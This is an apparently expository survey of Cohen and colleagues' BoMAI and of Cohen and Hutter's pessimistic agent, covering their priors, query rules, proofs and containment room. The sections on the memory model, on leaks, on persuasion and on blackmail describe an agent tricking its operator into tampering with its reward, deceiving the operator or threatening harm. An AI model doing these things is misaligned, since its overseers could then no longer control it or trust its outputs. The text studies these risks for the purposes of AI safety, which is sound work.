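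$$p_t = \sum_{m\ge 1} c_m \sum_{k} \min\left\{\kappa\,G_m(h_{<t-k})/m,\ 1\right\}, \qquad c_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}.$$

The index $k$ runs from 0 to $m-1$, or only to $t$ if the agent's history is shorter. As in Inq's rule, the sum includes stretches that could have started up to $m-1$ steps ago. If ten steps under the mentor look informative now, they will keep raising the query probability for the next nine steps, so the mentor has a real chance of completing them. The weights $c_m$ keep the total at or below 1. Single steps contribute at most 1/2, and stretches of ten steps at most 1/110.

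When it isn't querying, Mentee maximizes discounted reward under its full mixture of world-models. If the discount keeps its horizon bounded, it achieves vanishing queries and at least the mentor's level of reward, as BoMAI does. The proof closely follows the one for Inq. But Mentee lacks BoMAI's sealed room and short horizon, so nothing in its design removes the incentive to interfere with its reward.

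Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in the grid with traps, where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it queried the mentor on 6.7 per cent of its steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The result shows that the rule can work in practice in a small world with a mentor who already knows what to avoid.

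### A model that the causal diagram does not exclude

The causal diagram describes how the real room works, but BoMAI plans with a learned model. BoMAI has to learn that influencing the outside world is useless, and it can make accurate predictions without learning this.

In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number that a particular memory cell in the computer holds at some later time. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, these numbers have always been equal, so both models fit the agent's entire history. The prediction theorems don't distinguish between them either, because both models may be perfectly accurate about what the mentor does and what the agent has done so far.

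The typed-reward model and the memory model differ about one kind of plan. Suppose the agent can earn 70 in this episode by working honestly. It could also trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would eventually overwrite the memory cell with a higher number. The typed-reward model predicts no benefit from the trick, while the memory model may predict a total of 100. If BoMAI happened to plan with the memory model, it would carry out the trick, and the operator would leave the room and unknowingly help it take control of a computer.

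The same ambiguity about the source of reward makes AIXI dangerous, but here the interference happens after the door has opened. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent may behave badly even when the causal diagram of its situation looks reassuring.

### A prior that charges for memory

Cohen and colleagues respond with a prior that gives the memory model far less weight than the typed-reward model. They define every world-model by a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. It also has two tapes for calculations, one limited to $\ell$ cells and the other unlimited.

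The machine alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, it reads actions and writes observations and rewards. It can't move along the unlimited tape, so it has to do its calculations in the $\ell$ cells of the limited one.
- Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape for as long as it likes, but it can't write any observations or rewards. This phase ends as soon as it reads the next action.

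A model of the typed reward fits easily into this scheme. During the episode, it only has to track the room, which has finitely many possible states, so a finite number of cells is enough. The outside world is in effect frozen until the episode ends. The machine can then use the unlimited tape to work out where the operator goes, how the world changes as a result, and what state the room will be in when the next episode begins.

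The memory model has to write down the rewards during the episode, but they depend on what the operator will do after leaving and on what then happens to the memory cell. It must therefore simulate both the room and these outside events on the limited tape before the episode ends.

This lowers a model's prior weight, because each cell of the limited tape multiplies that weight by the space penalty $b$, a number between 0 and 1. If two models are otherwise equal and $b = 0.5$, the one that needs 30 more cells starts with about a billionth of the other's weight. With $b = 0.01$, the fraction is $10^{-60}$.

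The 2019 version charged only for the length of the limited tape. A Turing machine can also remember things through its internal states, and doubling their number has the same effect as adding one cell. A model could therefore have stored information about the outside world without paying this charge. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the journal version of the work, count the states as well. If a machine has $S$ states, and $N_S$ is the number of different machines with that many states, then

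$$\mathrm{Space}(\nu) = \ell + \log_2 S, \qquad w(\nu) \propto \frac{b^{\,\mathrm{Space}(\nu)}}{S^2\,N_S}.$$

They also prove that this prior has finite entropy, which the performance theorems require and which the 2019 version had simply assumed.

### Benign models and the safety theorem

To turn this idea into a theorem, Cohen and colleagues must define exactly which world-models they want BoMAI to avoid. A world-model only produces numbers, and no part of it has to correspond to a room or an operator. They therefore ask which real-world quantity its rewards match.

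Let $F$ be a feature of the real world with a value between 0 and 1, such as the reward the operator has just typed. A world-model models $F$ if, for every sequence of actions, its rewards have the same probabilities as the values $F$ would take in reality. Maximizing reward in the model is then the same as maximizing $F$ in the world. The model is benign if it models a feature that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The typed-reward model is benign, but the memory model is not, because the final content of the memory cell depends on what the agent induced the operator to do outside.

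The theorem relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which states that, with probability 1, any world-model that is not benign and makes sufficiently accurate predictions about the agent's actual behaviour uses more space than the true environment $\mu$. To be sufficiently accurate, a model must keep the total difference between its predictions and the truth over the entire future below a strict limit, so the assumption only has to cover very good models. The intuition is that modelling the room together with relevant parts of the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

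Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

$$\lim_{b\to 0} P^{\text{BoMAI}}_\mu\left[\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign for all } i > i_0\right] = 1$$

The main step is to show that if $b$ is small enough, BoMAI will probably stop selecting models that need more space than $\mu$. The proof combines all of these models into a single hypothesis $\rho$, with their total prior weight. Lowering $b$ reduces the weight of $\rho$ relative to that of $\mu$, so $b$ can be set low enough that $\mu$ starts with more than $c$ times the weight of $\rho$. Then $\rho$ can overtake $\mu$ only if the evidence favours it by a factor of $c$. Since $\mu$ is true, the probability that this happens infinitely often is at most $1/c$. For $c = 1000$, there is therefore a probability of at least 99.9 per cent that BoMAI eventually stops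 selecting models that need more space than $\mu$.

The convergence theorem from 2009 implies that, after some episode, the selected model is sufficiently accurate. With high probability, it also needs no more space than $\mu$. If it were not benign, it would need more space than $\mu$ by the Space Requirements Assumption, so it must be benign.

For any particular $b$, BoMAI may still have some chance of never settling on benign models. The designers can make this chance as small as they like by choosing a smaller $b$, but they can't use the theorem to calculate how small $b$ must be, because that depends on the true environment. The theorem also gives no estimate of $i_0$. Like the rest of the analysis, it assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent.

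### Memory use on the OpenAI Gym Leaderboard

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. On 3 September 2019, they consulted the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. For each environment, they considered the agents that used a neural network and scored above the median, and chose the one with the smallest network. The width of the network's largest hidden layer served as a rough measure of memory, and the number of dimensions of the environment's state as a measure of its size. They left out environments in which the agent sees raw pixels, where the number of dimensions would be misleading. Ten environments remained:

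| Environment | State dimensions | Width of largest hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width tends to increase with the number of dimensions, but this is weak support for the assumption. The programmers who submitted these agents wanted high scores and had no particular reason to find the smallest network that would work. The networks choose actions, and an agent can act well in an environment without being able to predict it in detail. The two BipedalWalker environments have the same number of dimensions, yet one network is four times as wide as the other, so width depends on something besides the size of the state.

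The table also compares unrelated environments, whereas the assumption concerns a room on its own and the same room with part of the outside world added. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing pairs of environments in which one contains the other, though they had found no existing data of that kind. They offer the table mainly to show that the assumption can be tested. The journal version moved the table from an appendix into the main text and left the ten figures unchanged.

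### Leaks from the room

The causal argument holds only if no information leaves the room while the agent acts. Cohen and colleagues sketch a room they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and an outer concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. To type, the operator interrupts laser beams that pass through the glass. If the pressure in either vacuum rises without the proper exit procedure, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure, though Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than coal mining.

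They consider four ways for information to travel: vibrations in matter, moving pieces of matter, light and gravitational waves. Vibrations cause the most trouble because something solid has to hold up the glass box. They propose to damp the vibrations in this support and mask the rest with random noise. They also consider whether the operator could signal by moving around, since a human body blocks neutrinos slightly better than air does, though a typical person blocks only about one every few years.

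This design keeps the leak below a chosen number of bits but does not eliminate it. A tiny leak matters less for BoMAI than for a far-sighted agent, because a leaked message could raise the current episode's reward only if its effects got back into the box before the episode ended.

The sketch has one person inside, and Cohen and colleagues do not explain where the mentor sits. A mentor outside would need a two-way link through all the walls to read the operator's messages and send texts back. BoMAI chooses no actions during the mentor's episodes, so it couldn't use the link then, but someone would have to close it reliably before each episode in which BoMAI acts.

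### Persuading the operator

Even inside the box, BoMAI can influence the operator at the screen, and it has an incentive to do so because it earns reward for answers that convince the operator. Correct answers earn more only to the extent that the operator can recognise that they are correct, and the operator has to judge them inside the room, before anyone has tried them out.

Cohen and colleagues reply that deception by an unambitious agent is not dangerous, so people can correct it by trial and error, as they do with present systems. If one of BoMAI's proposals turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team could go in with the next proposal and ask BoMAI for the best argument that it will fail. Each round would make the team more competent. But the counter-argument is also optimized to convince, so the team may need an answer to it, and then an answer to that. If people have to work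 through these arguments themselves, it could take an enormous number of episodes.

The journal version describes two variants that address this problem. One borrows from AI safety via debate, a 2018 scheme in which two agents argue for opposite answers and a human picks the winner. Cohen and colleagues would put both agents in the same sealed room and make both lose if the door opens before the debate is over. Neither agent could then benefit from gaining power outside the room and settling the debate by force.

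In the other variant, the operator ends each episode by reading a description of a possible event and stating a probability for it, instead of giving the agent a reward. The agent tries to make this probability as accurate as possible. Its score is the logarithm of the stated probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it doesn't. For an event that happens, a stated probability of 0.9 gives the agent a score of −0.11, and 0.1 gives it −2.30. The agent learns from a record of how past events turned out. It predicts this record as a sequence that its own actions cannot affect, so it has no incentive to try to make events come true. If the agent merely convinced the operator of something false, the operator would tend to make worse predictions, which would lower the agent's score.

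Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. Since it doesn't care about that world, it would have no reason to call off the threat once the episode ended. But they point out that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. They add that an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat available.

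This reply works against an open threat, but it is less convincing when the operator does not know that anything is wrong. Cohen and colleagues themselves mention that the operator might serve the agent unknowingly. BoMAI is useful only if people act on its answers, so it could, without ill intent, propose a drug that convinces the operator and then harms patients. The design is supposed to remove the agent's motive for planning harm outside the room, but the operators still have to catch its mistakes.

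### Before the limit

Both main theorems describe what happens eventually, and Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument for the time before that. The agent will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor can demonstrate this in early episodes. It should take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world, because that requires a detailed picture of a place it never observes directly. By the time BoMAI could be dangerous, it would already believe that such plans earn it no reward. Cohen and colleagues concede that some readers will regard this argument as hand-waving.

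The argument is reasonable against plans to leave the room early and collect reward outside, but it is weaker against the memory model. An agent that plans with the memory model can predict that the computer will record zeros after the door opens and that someone will later overwrite them. Every early exit the mentor demonstrates fits both models equally well.

A small $b$ in the space penalty guarantees a higher probability of eventual safety, but it also favours crude models that use very little memory. Suppose an accurate model of the room needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one and is otherwise equally probable. With $b = 0.5$, the agent needs 1,000 bits of evidence before it prefers the accurate model. With $b = 10^{-6}$, it needs about 20,000 bits. Reducing $b$ therefore lengthens the period in which the agent works with poor models and no theorem covers its behaviour.

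### An assumption that replaced earlier ones

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues posted an early version of their paper, titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, to look for objections. They offered prizes of at least $15 each for comments, up to a total of $365, and waited for the forum's response before posting the paper to a preprint server. That version derived its result from four assumptions and used a prior that penalized the length of a machine's description.

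The discussion led to changes in the agent's prior. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the agent would behave very strangely within any finite time, and Cohen and colleagues switched to penalizing the number of a machine's states. By February 2020 they had replaced the prior. According to the post's edit log, the new prior made two of the earlier assumptions obsolete, and the argument now depended on the Space Requirements Assumption. Throughout these changes, the agent lacked an incentive because of the room and the short horizon, but the designers had to rebuild the prior so that the agent would recognise this.

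The present assumption is easier to understand and test than a claim about which programs are natural. It is plausible for models like the memory model, which have to simulate the room and something more. But it must hold for every accurate model that isn't benign, and Cohen and colleagues note that this includes models whose rewards match nothing recognisable in the world. The intuition about simulating extra surroundings does not apply to those models, and neither the leaderboard figures nor the proof rules out that some of them are small.

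## The pessimistic agent of 2020: how it plans and when it asks

BoMAI's safety argument depends on a sealed room, a short horizon and an assumption about memory. The agent that Cohen and Hutter published in 2020 runs continuously, without a sealed room or episodes, and discounts future reward by a constant $\gamma$. It is cautious because it judges every policy by the worst result that any plausible world-model predicts. When the mentor might earn more than that, the agent can ask the mentor to choose the next action.

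### Planning for the worst plausible world

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and works down the list until the models it has taken hold more than a share $\beta$ of its total belief. The designers choose $\beta$, the pessimism level, between 0 and 1. If $\nu^k$ is the model with the $k$-th largest weight, the plausible set is

$$\mathcal{M}^\beta_t = \{\nu^1,\dots,\nu^n\}, \qquad n = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{j=1}^{k} w(\nu^j\mid h_{<t}) > \beta\Big\}.$$

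The lowest value a policy has in any model of this set is its pessimistic value. The agent picks the policy with the highest one:

$$\pi^\beta_t \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

The agent carries out only the first action of this policy. At the next step it has a new posterior, so it forms a new plausible set and a new plan.

Suppose the agent has three world-models left and can choose between a familiar action and a novel one:

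| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the familiar action | Value of the novel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.90$, the set contains only models A and B, whose weights add up to 0.95. The novel action is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the agent takes it. With $\beta = 0.96$, model C enters the set and the novel action's worst-case value drops to 0, so the agent takes the familiar action. A Bayesian agent that averaged over the three models would value the novel action at 0.82 and take it regardless of what the designers thought of the risk. In the earlier lever example, where the model with the trap has a weight of 0.25, the pessimistic agent leaves the lever alone at any $\beta$ of 0.75 or more.

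If the most probable model alone has more weight than $\beta$, the plausible set contains only that model, and the agent plans with a single model as BoMAI does. A $\beta$ of 1 would include every model. A rich model class always contains some models in which no action earns any reward, so every policy would have a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent would have no basis for choosing. Matthias Heger proposed an algorithm in 1994 that maximizes the worst possible return, and Chris Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

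With an infinite model class, the agent can't compute every posterior weight before ranking the models, so the pseudocode in Cohen and Hutter's appendix goes through them in decreasing order of prior weight. Each observation multiplies a model's weight by a probability, which is at most 1, so its unnormalized weight never increases. Once the agent has found enough models whose unnormalized weights are above the prior weight of the next unchecked model, no later model can outrank them.

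### Plans that the agent abandons

An agent that takes a minimum over models, unlike one that averages over them, may make a plan and then refuse to carry it out. Suppose that in two plausible models, the agent can enter a room, where it will see a red or a green light with equal probability and can then place a bet. In one model, the bet is worth 1 after red and 0 after green, and in the other it is the reverse. Before the light comes on, the bet is worth 0.5 in both models, so the agent enters the room and passes up an alternative worth 0.4. After either color, the bet is worth 0 in one of the models, so the agent instead takes a consolation prize worth 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 it passed up.

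The appendix's pseudocode would behave differently here. It takes the minimum over the plausible models separately at every planning step, as if the worst model could change along the way, so it values the bet at 0 from the start and takes the 0.4. Cohen and Hutter present it as an approximation of their agent, but it can be more pessimistic than that agent, which takes a single minimum over the models for each whole policy.

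### When the agent asks

Like BoMAI, the agent also has hypotheses about the mentor's policy, here called mentor-models. At every step it goes through the following procedure:

1. It draws one world-model $\hat\nu$ and one mentor-model $\hat\pi$ at random from its posteriors.
2. It computes $X = V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat\nu}(h_{<t})$, the value the mentor would achieve from now on if both were true.
3. It computes $Y$, the pessimistic value of its own best policy.
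4. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
5. It queries the mentor if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$. Otherwise it acts on its own plan.

Thompson sampling also draws a hypothesis from the posterior, but this agent uses the draw only to decide whether to ask the mentor. If $Y = 0.6$ and the sampled models give $X = 0.8$, the agent asks when $Z$ is below 0.2, which happens with probability 0.1.

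The noise must have some chance of falling below any given positive number, so that even a small advantage of the mentor sometimes leads to a query. It must also have some chance of exceeding 1, in which case the agent chooses the action itself, because values never exceed 1. With $Z$ uniform up to 2, the query probability is at most one half, except when $Y = 0$, when the agent always asks.

The three models in the table show how the rule and the plan interact. When $\beta = 0.96$, the agent itself prefers the familiar action and $Y = 0.6$. Suppose it is sure that the mentor would take the novel one. It then asks with probability 0.15 if it samples model A, for which $X = 0.9$, with probability 0.1 if it samples model B, and never if it samples model C. Overall, it asks at 12.5 per cent of such steps. If the mentor then takes the novel action and receives any reward at all, the reward refutes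 model C, and from then on the agent can take the novel action itself.

If the agent is instead sure that the mentor would take the familiar action, $X$ is 0.6 whichever model it samples, so it never asks, even though its models disagree completely about the novel action. The rule compares values and does not measure disagreement. BoMAI and Mentee, which query in proportion to expected information gain, would also ask to settle questions that don't affect reward, such as the colour of the next light.

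Disagreement between models still matters because it lowers $Y$. If all the models agreed, the agent could do whatever the mentor would do and be certain of the same value, so $X$ could not exceed $Y$. When plausible models disagree about a policy, the lowest estimate counts towards $Y$, while $X$ may come from a model with a higher one. With $\beta = 0.90$, model C would drop out of the set and $Y$ would rise to 0.8. The agent would then ask at only 3 per cent of steps if it expected the mentor to take the novel action.

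### Waiting at the start

A new agent with a high $\beta$ will often find that $Y = 0$, because its plausible set includes models in which every action yields no reward. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later essay, describes the minimum as the choice of an adversary, who picks a world-model that fits the observations well enough and makes the agent's plan look bad. The essay points out that the agent can't act if the adversary can plausibly predict disaster for every action. The remedy is more data from actions that turned out well, which the mentor supplies in the 2020 design.

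How long this takes depends on $\beta$. Suppose half of the prior weight belongs to the true environment, where rewards are always positive, and half to models in which all rewards stop at step $n$, whatever anyone does, with weights proportional to $1/(n(n+1))$. After $N$ rewarding steps, only those of these models with a later stopping point remain possible, and the true environment has posterior weight $(N+1)/(N+2)$. Until that weight exceeds $\beta$, the plausible set contains the model in which rewards stop immediately, so $Y = 0$ and the agent asks. It first acts on its own after 9 steps if $\beta = 0.9$, after 99 steps if $\beta = 0.99$, and after 999 steps if $\beta = 0.999$.

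Cohen and Hutter therefore assume that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. The agent may still consider a reward of 0 possible, but it never observes one. Its pessimistic value must eventually rise above 0, so a value of 0 causes only finitely many queries. In an Alignment Forum post introducing the agent, Cohen added that if the operators failed to keep to this minimum reward, the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

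As with BoMAI, the theorems also assume that the truth is in both classes, but they don't need priors with finite entropy.

### Merging of top opinions

The performance results rest on a lemma that Cohen and Hutter call Merging of Top Opinions. It states that, with probability 1, all the models in the plausible set come to make correct predictions about what will really happen:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t} d\left(P_\nu, P_\mu \mid h_{<t}\right) = 0$$

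Here $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any future event, however distant, given that the agent continues its actual behaviour, including its queries.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related result in 1962, and Hutter proved in 2009 that any single model either merges with the truth in this way or loses all its weight. This is not quite enough, because the plausible set changes with every observation. Weight could conceivably pass along an endless list of wrong models, each losing its weight as the next gains it. Each model would then satisfy Hutter's result, but the set would always contain a wrong one.

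Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of the posterior weights add up to 1, so no weight is lost to models ever further down the list. Their proof groups all but finitely many models into a single block with a very small prior weight. To keep regaining a sizeable share of the posterior, the block would repeatedly have to assign the observations a far higher probability than the true environment does, which is improbable for the same reason as in the BoMAI proof. For example, if the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01 and the block has one of $10^{-6}$, the chance that the block's share rises above 0.1 infinitely often is at most one in a thousand.

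After some time, the plausible set contains only models from a fixed, finite collection, each of which keeps positive weight in the limit. By Hutter's result, all the models in this collection merge with the truth.

The lemma does not cover actions that nobody takes. In the three-model example, if neither the agent nor the mentor ever takes the novel action, model C may predict everything else perfectly and keep its weight of 0.05 forever. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a second lemma. If the agent repeatedly has at least some fixed chance of acting as another policy would, its plausible models also come to predict that policy's results correctly on those occasions. Queries create such chances for the mentor's policy.

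### Why exploiting surpasses exploring

The main performance theorem concerns any pair of a world-model $\nu$ and a mentor-model $\pi$ that the agent never rules out, meaning that their joint weight stays above some positive number. For each such pair, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^\beta}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\nu(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0,$$

where $\pi^\beta$ is the agent's own policy. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much in reality as the pair promises.

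The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a surviving pair keeps predicting a value at least 0.07 higher than the agent's true value. The agent's pessimistic value comes close to its true value, so the agent asks the mentor whenever it samples this pair and the noise is small, which happens with some fixed positive probability. The pair's mentor-model must also predict the mentor's actions well on these occasions, or it would lose its weight.

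The mentor therefore keeps getting the chance to act for one step, and the plausible models learn what follows from that step. If the extra reward that the pair predicts came immediately, all the plausible models would predict it too, and the pessimistic plan would already include it. The extra reward must therefore come after the first step. The agent then has a fixed chance of asking again, and its models learn what happens over two steps. By the same argument, the extra reward must come after the second step, then after the third, and so on.

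This cannot continue indefinitely, because future rewards are discounted. All the rewards after $k$ steps can add at most $\gamma^k$ to the value at the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the proof reaches a contradiction once it has moved the extra reward 349 steps into the future, where it would add less than 0.03 to that value.

Cohen and Hutter state in their proof that the agent's policy maximizes the pessimistic value, but their definition guarantees this only for the plan the agent makes at each moment. The policy that results from constant replanning can do worse, as in the example of the red and green light. This step of the proof seems to need a further argument, or a definition closer to the one in the pseudocode.

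When the pair consists of the true environment and the mentor's true policy, it survives with probability 1, so the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, as Mentee's does. The probability of a query also goes to zero. Both results hold for every $\beta$ below 1, so even an extremely pessimistic agent eventually reaches the mentor's level. But like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee does not account for damage the agent has already done. The agent's protection against traps comes from the separate theorem about unprecedented events.

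The proof gives no useful estimate of how long the agent takes to catch up. Suppose the surviving world-model and mentor-model each have a weight of 0.1, and the noise must be below 0.01. The agent then asks with a probability of at least 0.00005 at each relevant step, so the lower bound on its chance of asking 349 times in a row is about $10^{-1501}$. The real chance may be far higher, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, list this as a weakness of the 2020 design, which matches a single mentor only in the limit and has no convergence rate. They also consider its sampling and its minimum over world-models more complicated than necessary.

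### A mentor who flips a coin

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether a sufficiently pessimistic agent would just imitate its mentor. They found a simple case in which it does not. At each step, the agent chooses heads for a reward of 1 or tails for a reward of 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so the mentor's value is 0.75.

By the theorem on mentor-level performance, the agent must eventually earn at least about 0.75 as well. The next step relies on the agent's own policy being deterministic and on the agent hardly ever querying by this point. Suppose the agent chooses tails, and heads makes up no more than half of every stretch of steps that starts there. The best it can then do is alternate, starting with tails, which is worth about 0.737 when $\gamma = 0.9$. This is less than 0.75, so each tails must begin a stretch in which the agent chooses heads more than half the time.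 The share of heads over the agent's whole life therefore stays above one half.

The result holds for every $\beta$ below 1. An observer who suspected a slight bias towards heads would eventually become 99 per cent certain that the coin was not fair. If the mentor made all the choices, this would probably never happen. Raising $\beta$ makes the agent more reluctant to cause unprecedented events, but its behaviour can still be distinguished from the mentor's.

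The theorem guarantees only a small improvement. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the proof guarantees about 51 per cent heads, although an agent that understood the game would always choose heads. A very pessimistic agent might avoid long runs of heads because its plausible set could include a model in which an unusually long run ends all reward. It would then interrupt its runs until the mentor's coin happened to produce a longer one.

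### Could it do much better than a person?

An imitation learner would also be expected to reach the mentor's level while asking less and less. Cohen and Hutter accept that the value of the 2020 design therefore depends on whether it would do significantly better than some mentors. No theorem shows whether it would in complex environments. The only stronger performance guarantee they know of for general environments is asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to try everything, including what is fatal. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, develops an imitation learner of this kind alongside the pessimistic agent.

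They argue informally instead. An agent with $\beta$ near 0 plans with its most probable model and comes close to optimal behaviour by definition. People do not act optimally, so such an agent should do much better than humans on most tasks. A more pessimistic agent should still do somewhat better than a human mentor, unless performance drops sharply as $\beta$ rises.

Cohen and Hutter also suggest a way to estimate how much better the agent could do. If a careful reasoner could be more than 99 per cent sure of a pattern from what people routinely observe, an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.99 should be able to act on it. The estimate then depends on how often people fail to notice and use such patterns, and Cohen and Hutter hesitantly answer "very often".

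The first argument assumes no sharp drop, but the three-model example has one. As $\beta$ rises past 0.95, the value of the agent's choice, averaged over its own beliefs, falls from 0.82 to 0.6. In a rich model class, many small steps of this kind could add up to a gradual decline, but the paper does not show that they would.

The second argument does not account for how the agent builds its plausible set, which is by ranking individual models without adding up the weights of those that share a pattern. Suppose 990 models with a weight of 0.001 each contain a pattern, and a single model with a weight of 0.01 lacks it. The agent is 99 per cent sure of the pattern. But the model without the pattern has the largest weight, so it enters the plausible set first, even with a $\beta$ of 0.9, and the agent plans as though the pattern might fail. Cohen and Hutter offer their estimate only as a rough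 guide, and it works best when no single model that lacks the pattern has much weight.

In his forum post, Cohen was more doubtful about the agent's usefulness. He was almost certain that a higher $\beta$ makes the agent less likely to exceed human performance, though he hadn't tried to prove it. He was unsure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could confidently call safe, and thought it might never become much better than a human at that level. He noted that the agent is intractable, and that the safety results might not hold for practical approximations.

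Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Cohen and Hutter's work under the same post, was concerned that such an agent might always defer to its mentor and so be useless. The theorem rules out permanent deferral for any $\beta$ below 1, because the query probability goes to zero, but it gives no bound on how long this takes. In the example where rewards might stop at any step, an agent whose $\beta$ is one billionth below 1 would leave about the first billion decisions to its mentor.

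## What the pessimistic agent's safety theorem guarantees

The agent's main safety guarantee often requires a pessimism level even closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter call this result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Roughly, if something has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to make it happen. The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent, or even know how to describe it.

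### Events and the programs that recognise them

An event $E$ is a set of histories that end with an action. It happens at step $t$ if the history so far, together with the action just chosen, belongs to the set. Pressing a particular red button is an event. In the forum post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen gives the more serious example of everyone probably being about to die. This event contains every history whose latest action makes that outcome likely.

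The theorem covers an event only if a program can recognise it within certain time and memory limits. The designers choose a set of time limits $\mathcal{F}$ and a set of memory limits $\mathcal{G}$. The model class contains every world-model that a program can simulate within some pair of these limits, and the true environment must be in this class. An event qualifies if a program can check for it at step $t$ in time $f(t)/t$, for some $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, and within some memory limit in $\mathcal{G}$.

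The time limit is divided by $t$ because a world-model that detects the event has to check for it at every step. If each of $t$ checks takes at most $f(t)/t$, together they take at most $f(t)$. With polynomial time limits and unlimited memory, the division makes no difference, and the theorem covers every event that a polynomial-time program can recognise.

For such an event, Cohen and Hutter prove that there is a constant $c_E > 0$ for which

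$$P\left[\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E\right] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

The probability is calculated under the true environment and the agent's actual behaviour, including its queries. The guarantee is that if $E$ has not happened before step $t$, then either it doesn't happen at step $t$ or the mentor chose the action. The bound applies to the agent's whole lifetime, however long, and the chance of failure goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1.

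### The model in which everything ends

The proof uses an imaginary environment, $\mu_E$, which behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 at every step from then on. A program can simulate $\mu_E$ by simulating $\mu$ and checking for $E$ at each step. This stays within the limits because the designers choose sets of limits that are closed under addition. The model class therefore contains $\mu_E$, and the agent gives it a positive prior weight. The constant in the theorem is the ratio of the two prior weights, $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$.

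Until $E$ happens, the two world-models give every observation and reward the same probability. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so

$$w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t}) = c_E\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t}).$$

The agent cannot learn that $\mu_E$ is false unless someone causes $E$. As long as the true environment keeps a reasonable weight, $\mu_E$ keeps a fixed fraction of that weight.

The true model can lose weight through bad luck. Suppose it and a false model each start with weight 0.5, and the true model assigns probability 0.9 to a lamp lighting up, while the false one assigns 0.3. If the lamp lights, the true model's weight rises to 0.75. If it stays dark, which happens one time in ten, the weight falls to 0.125. The reciprocal of the weight starts at 2 and becomes either 1.33 or 8, but its average stays at 2, because 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.

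A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. By Doob's inequality, the chance that a non-negative martingale ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. Cohen and Hutter explain this by treating the martingale as the price of a share. If the price had more than a 1 per cent chance of rising a hundredfold, an investor could buy at the start, sell once it had done so, and make a profit on average. No strategy can do that when the price's expected change is always zero.

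Applied to the reciprocal of the true model's weight, the inequality gives

$$P\left[\inf_t w(\mu\mid h_{<t}) \le \frac{w(\mu)}{c}\right] \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

This holds whatever policy the agent or the mentor follows.

The agent plans with a plausible set of models that together hold more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. The models outside the set have a combined weight below $1-\beta$, so any model with a weight above $1-\beta$ must be in the set. Suppose $\mu_E$ has that much weight, and the agent considers a plan whose first action would cause $E$. The plan earns nothing in $\mu_E$, so its pessimistic value is 0. The agent prefers another plan if one has a positive pessimistic value and otherwise asks the mentor, so it does not cause $E$ itself.

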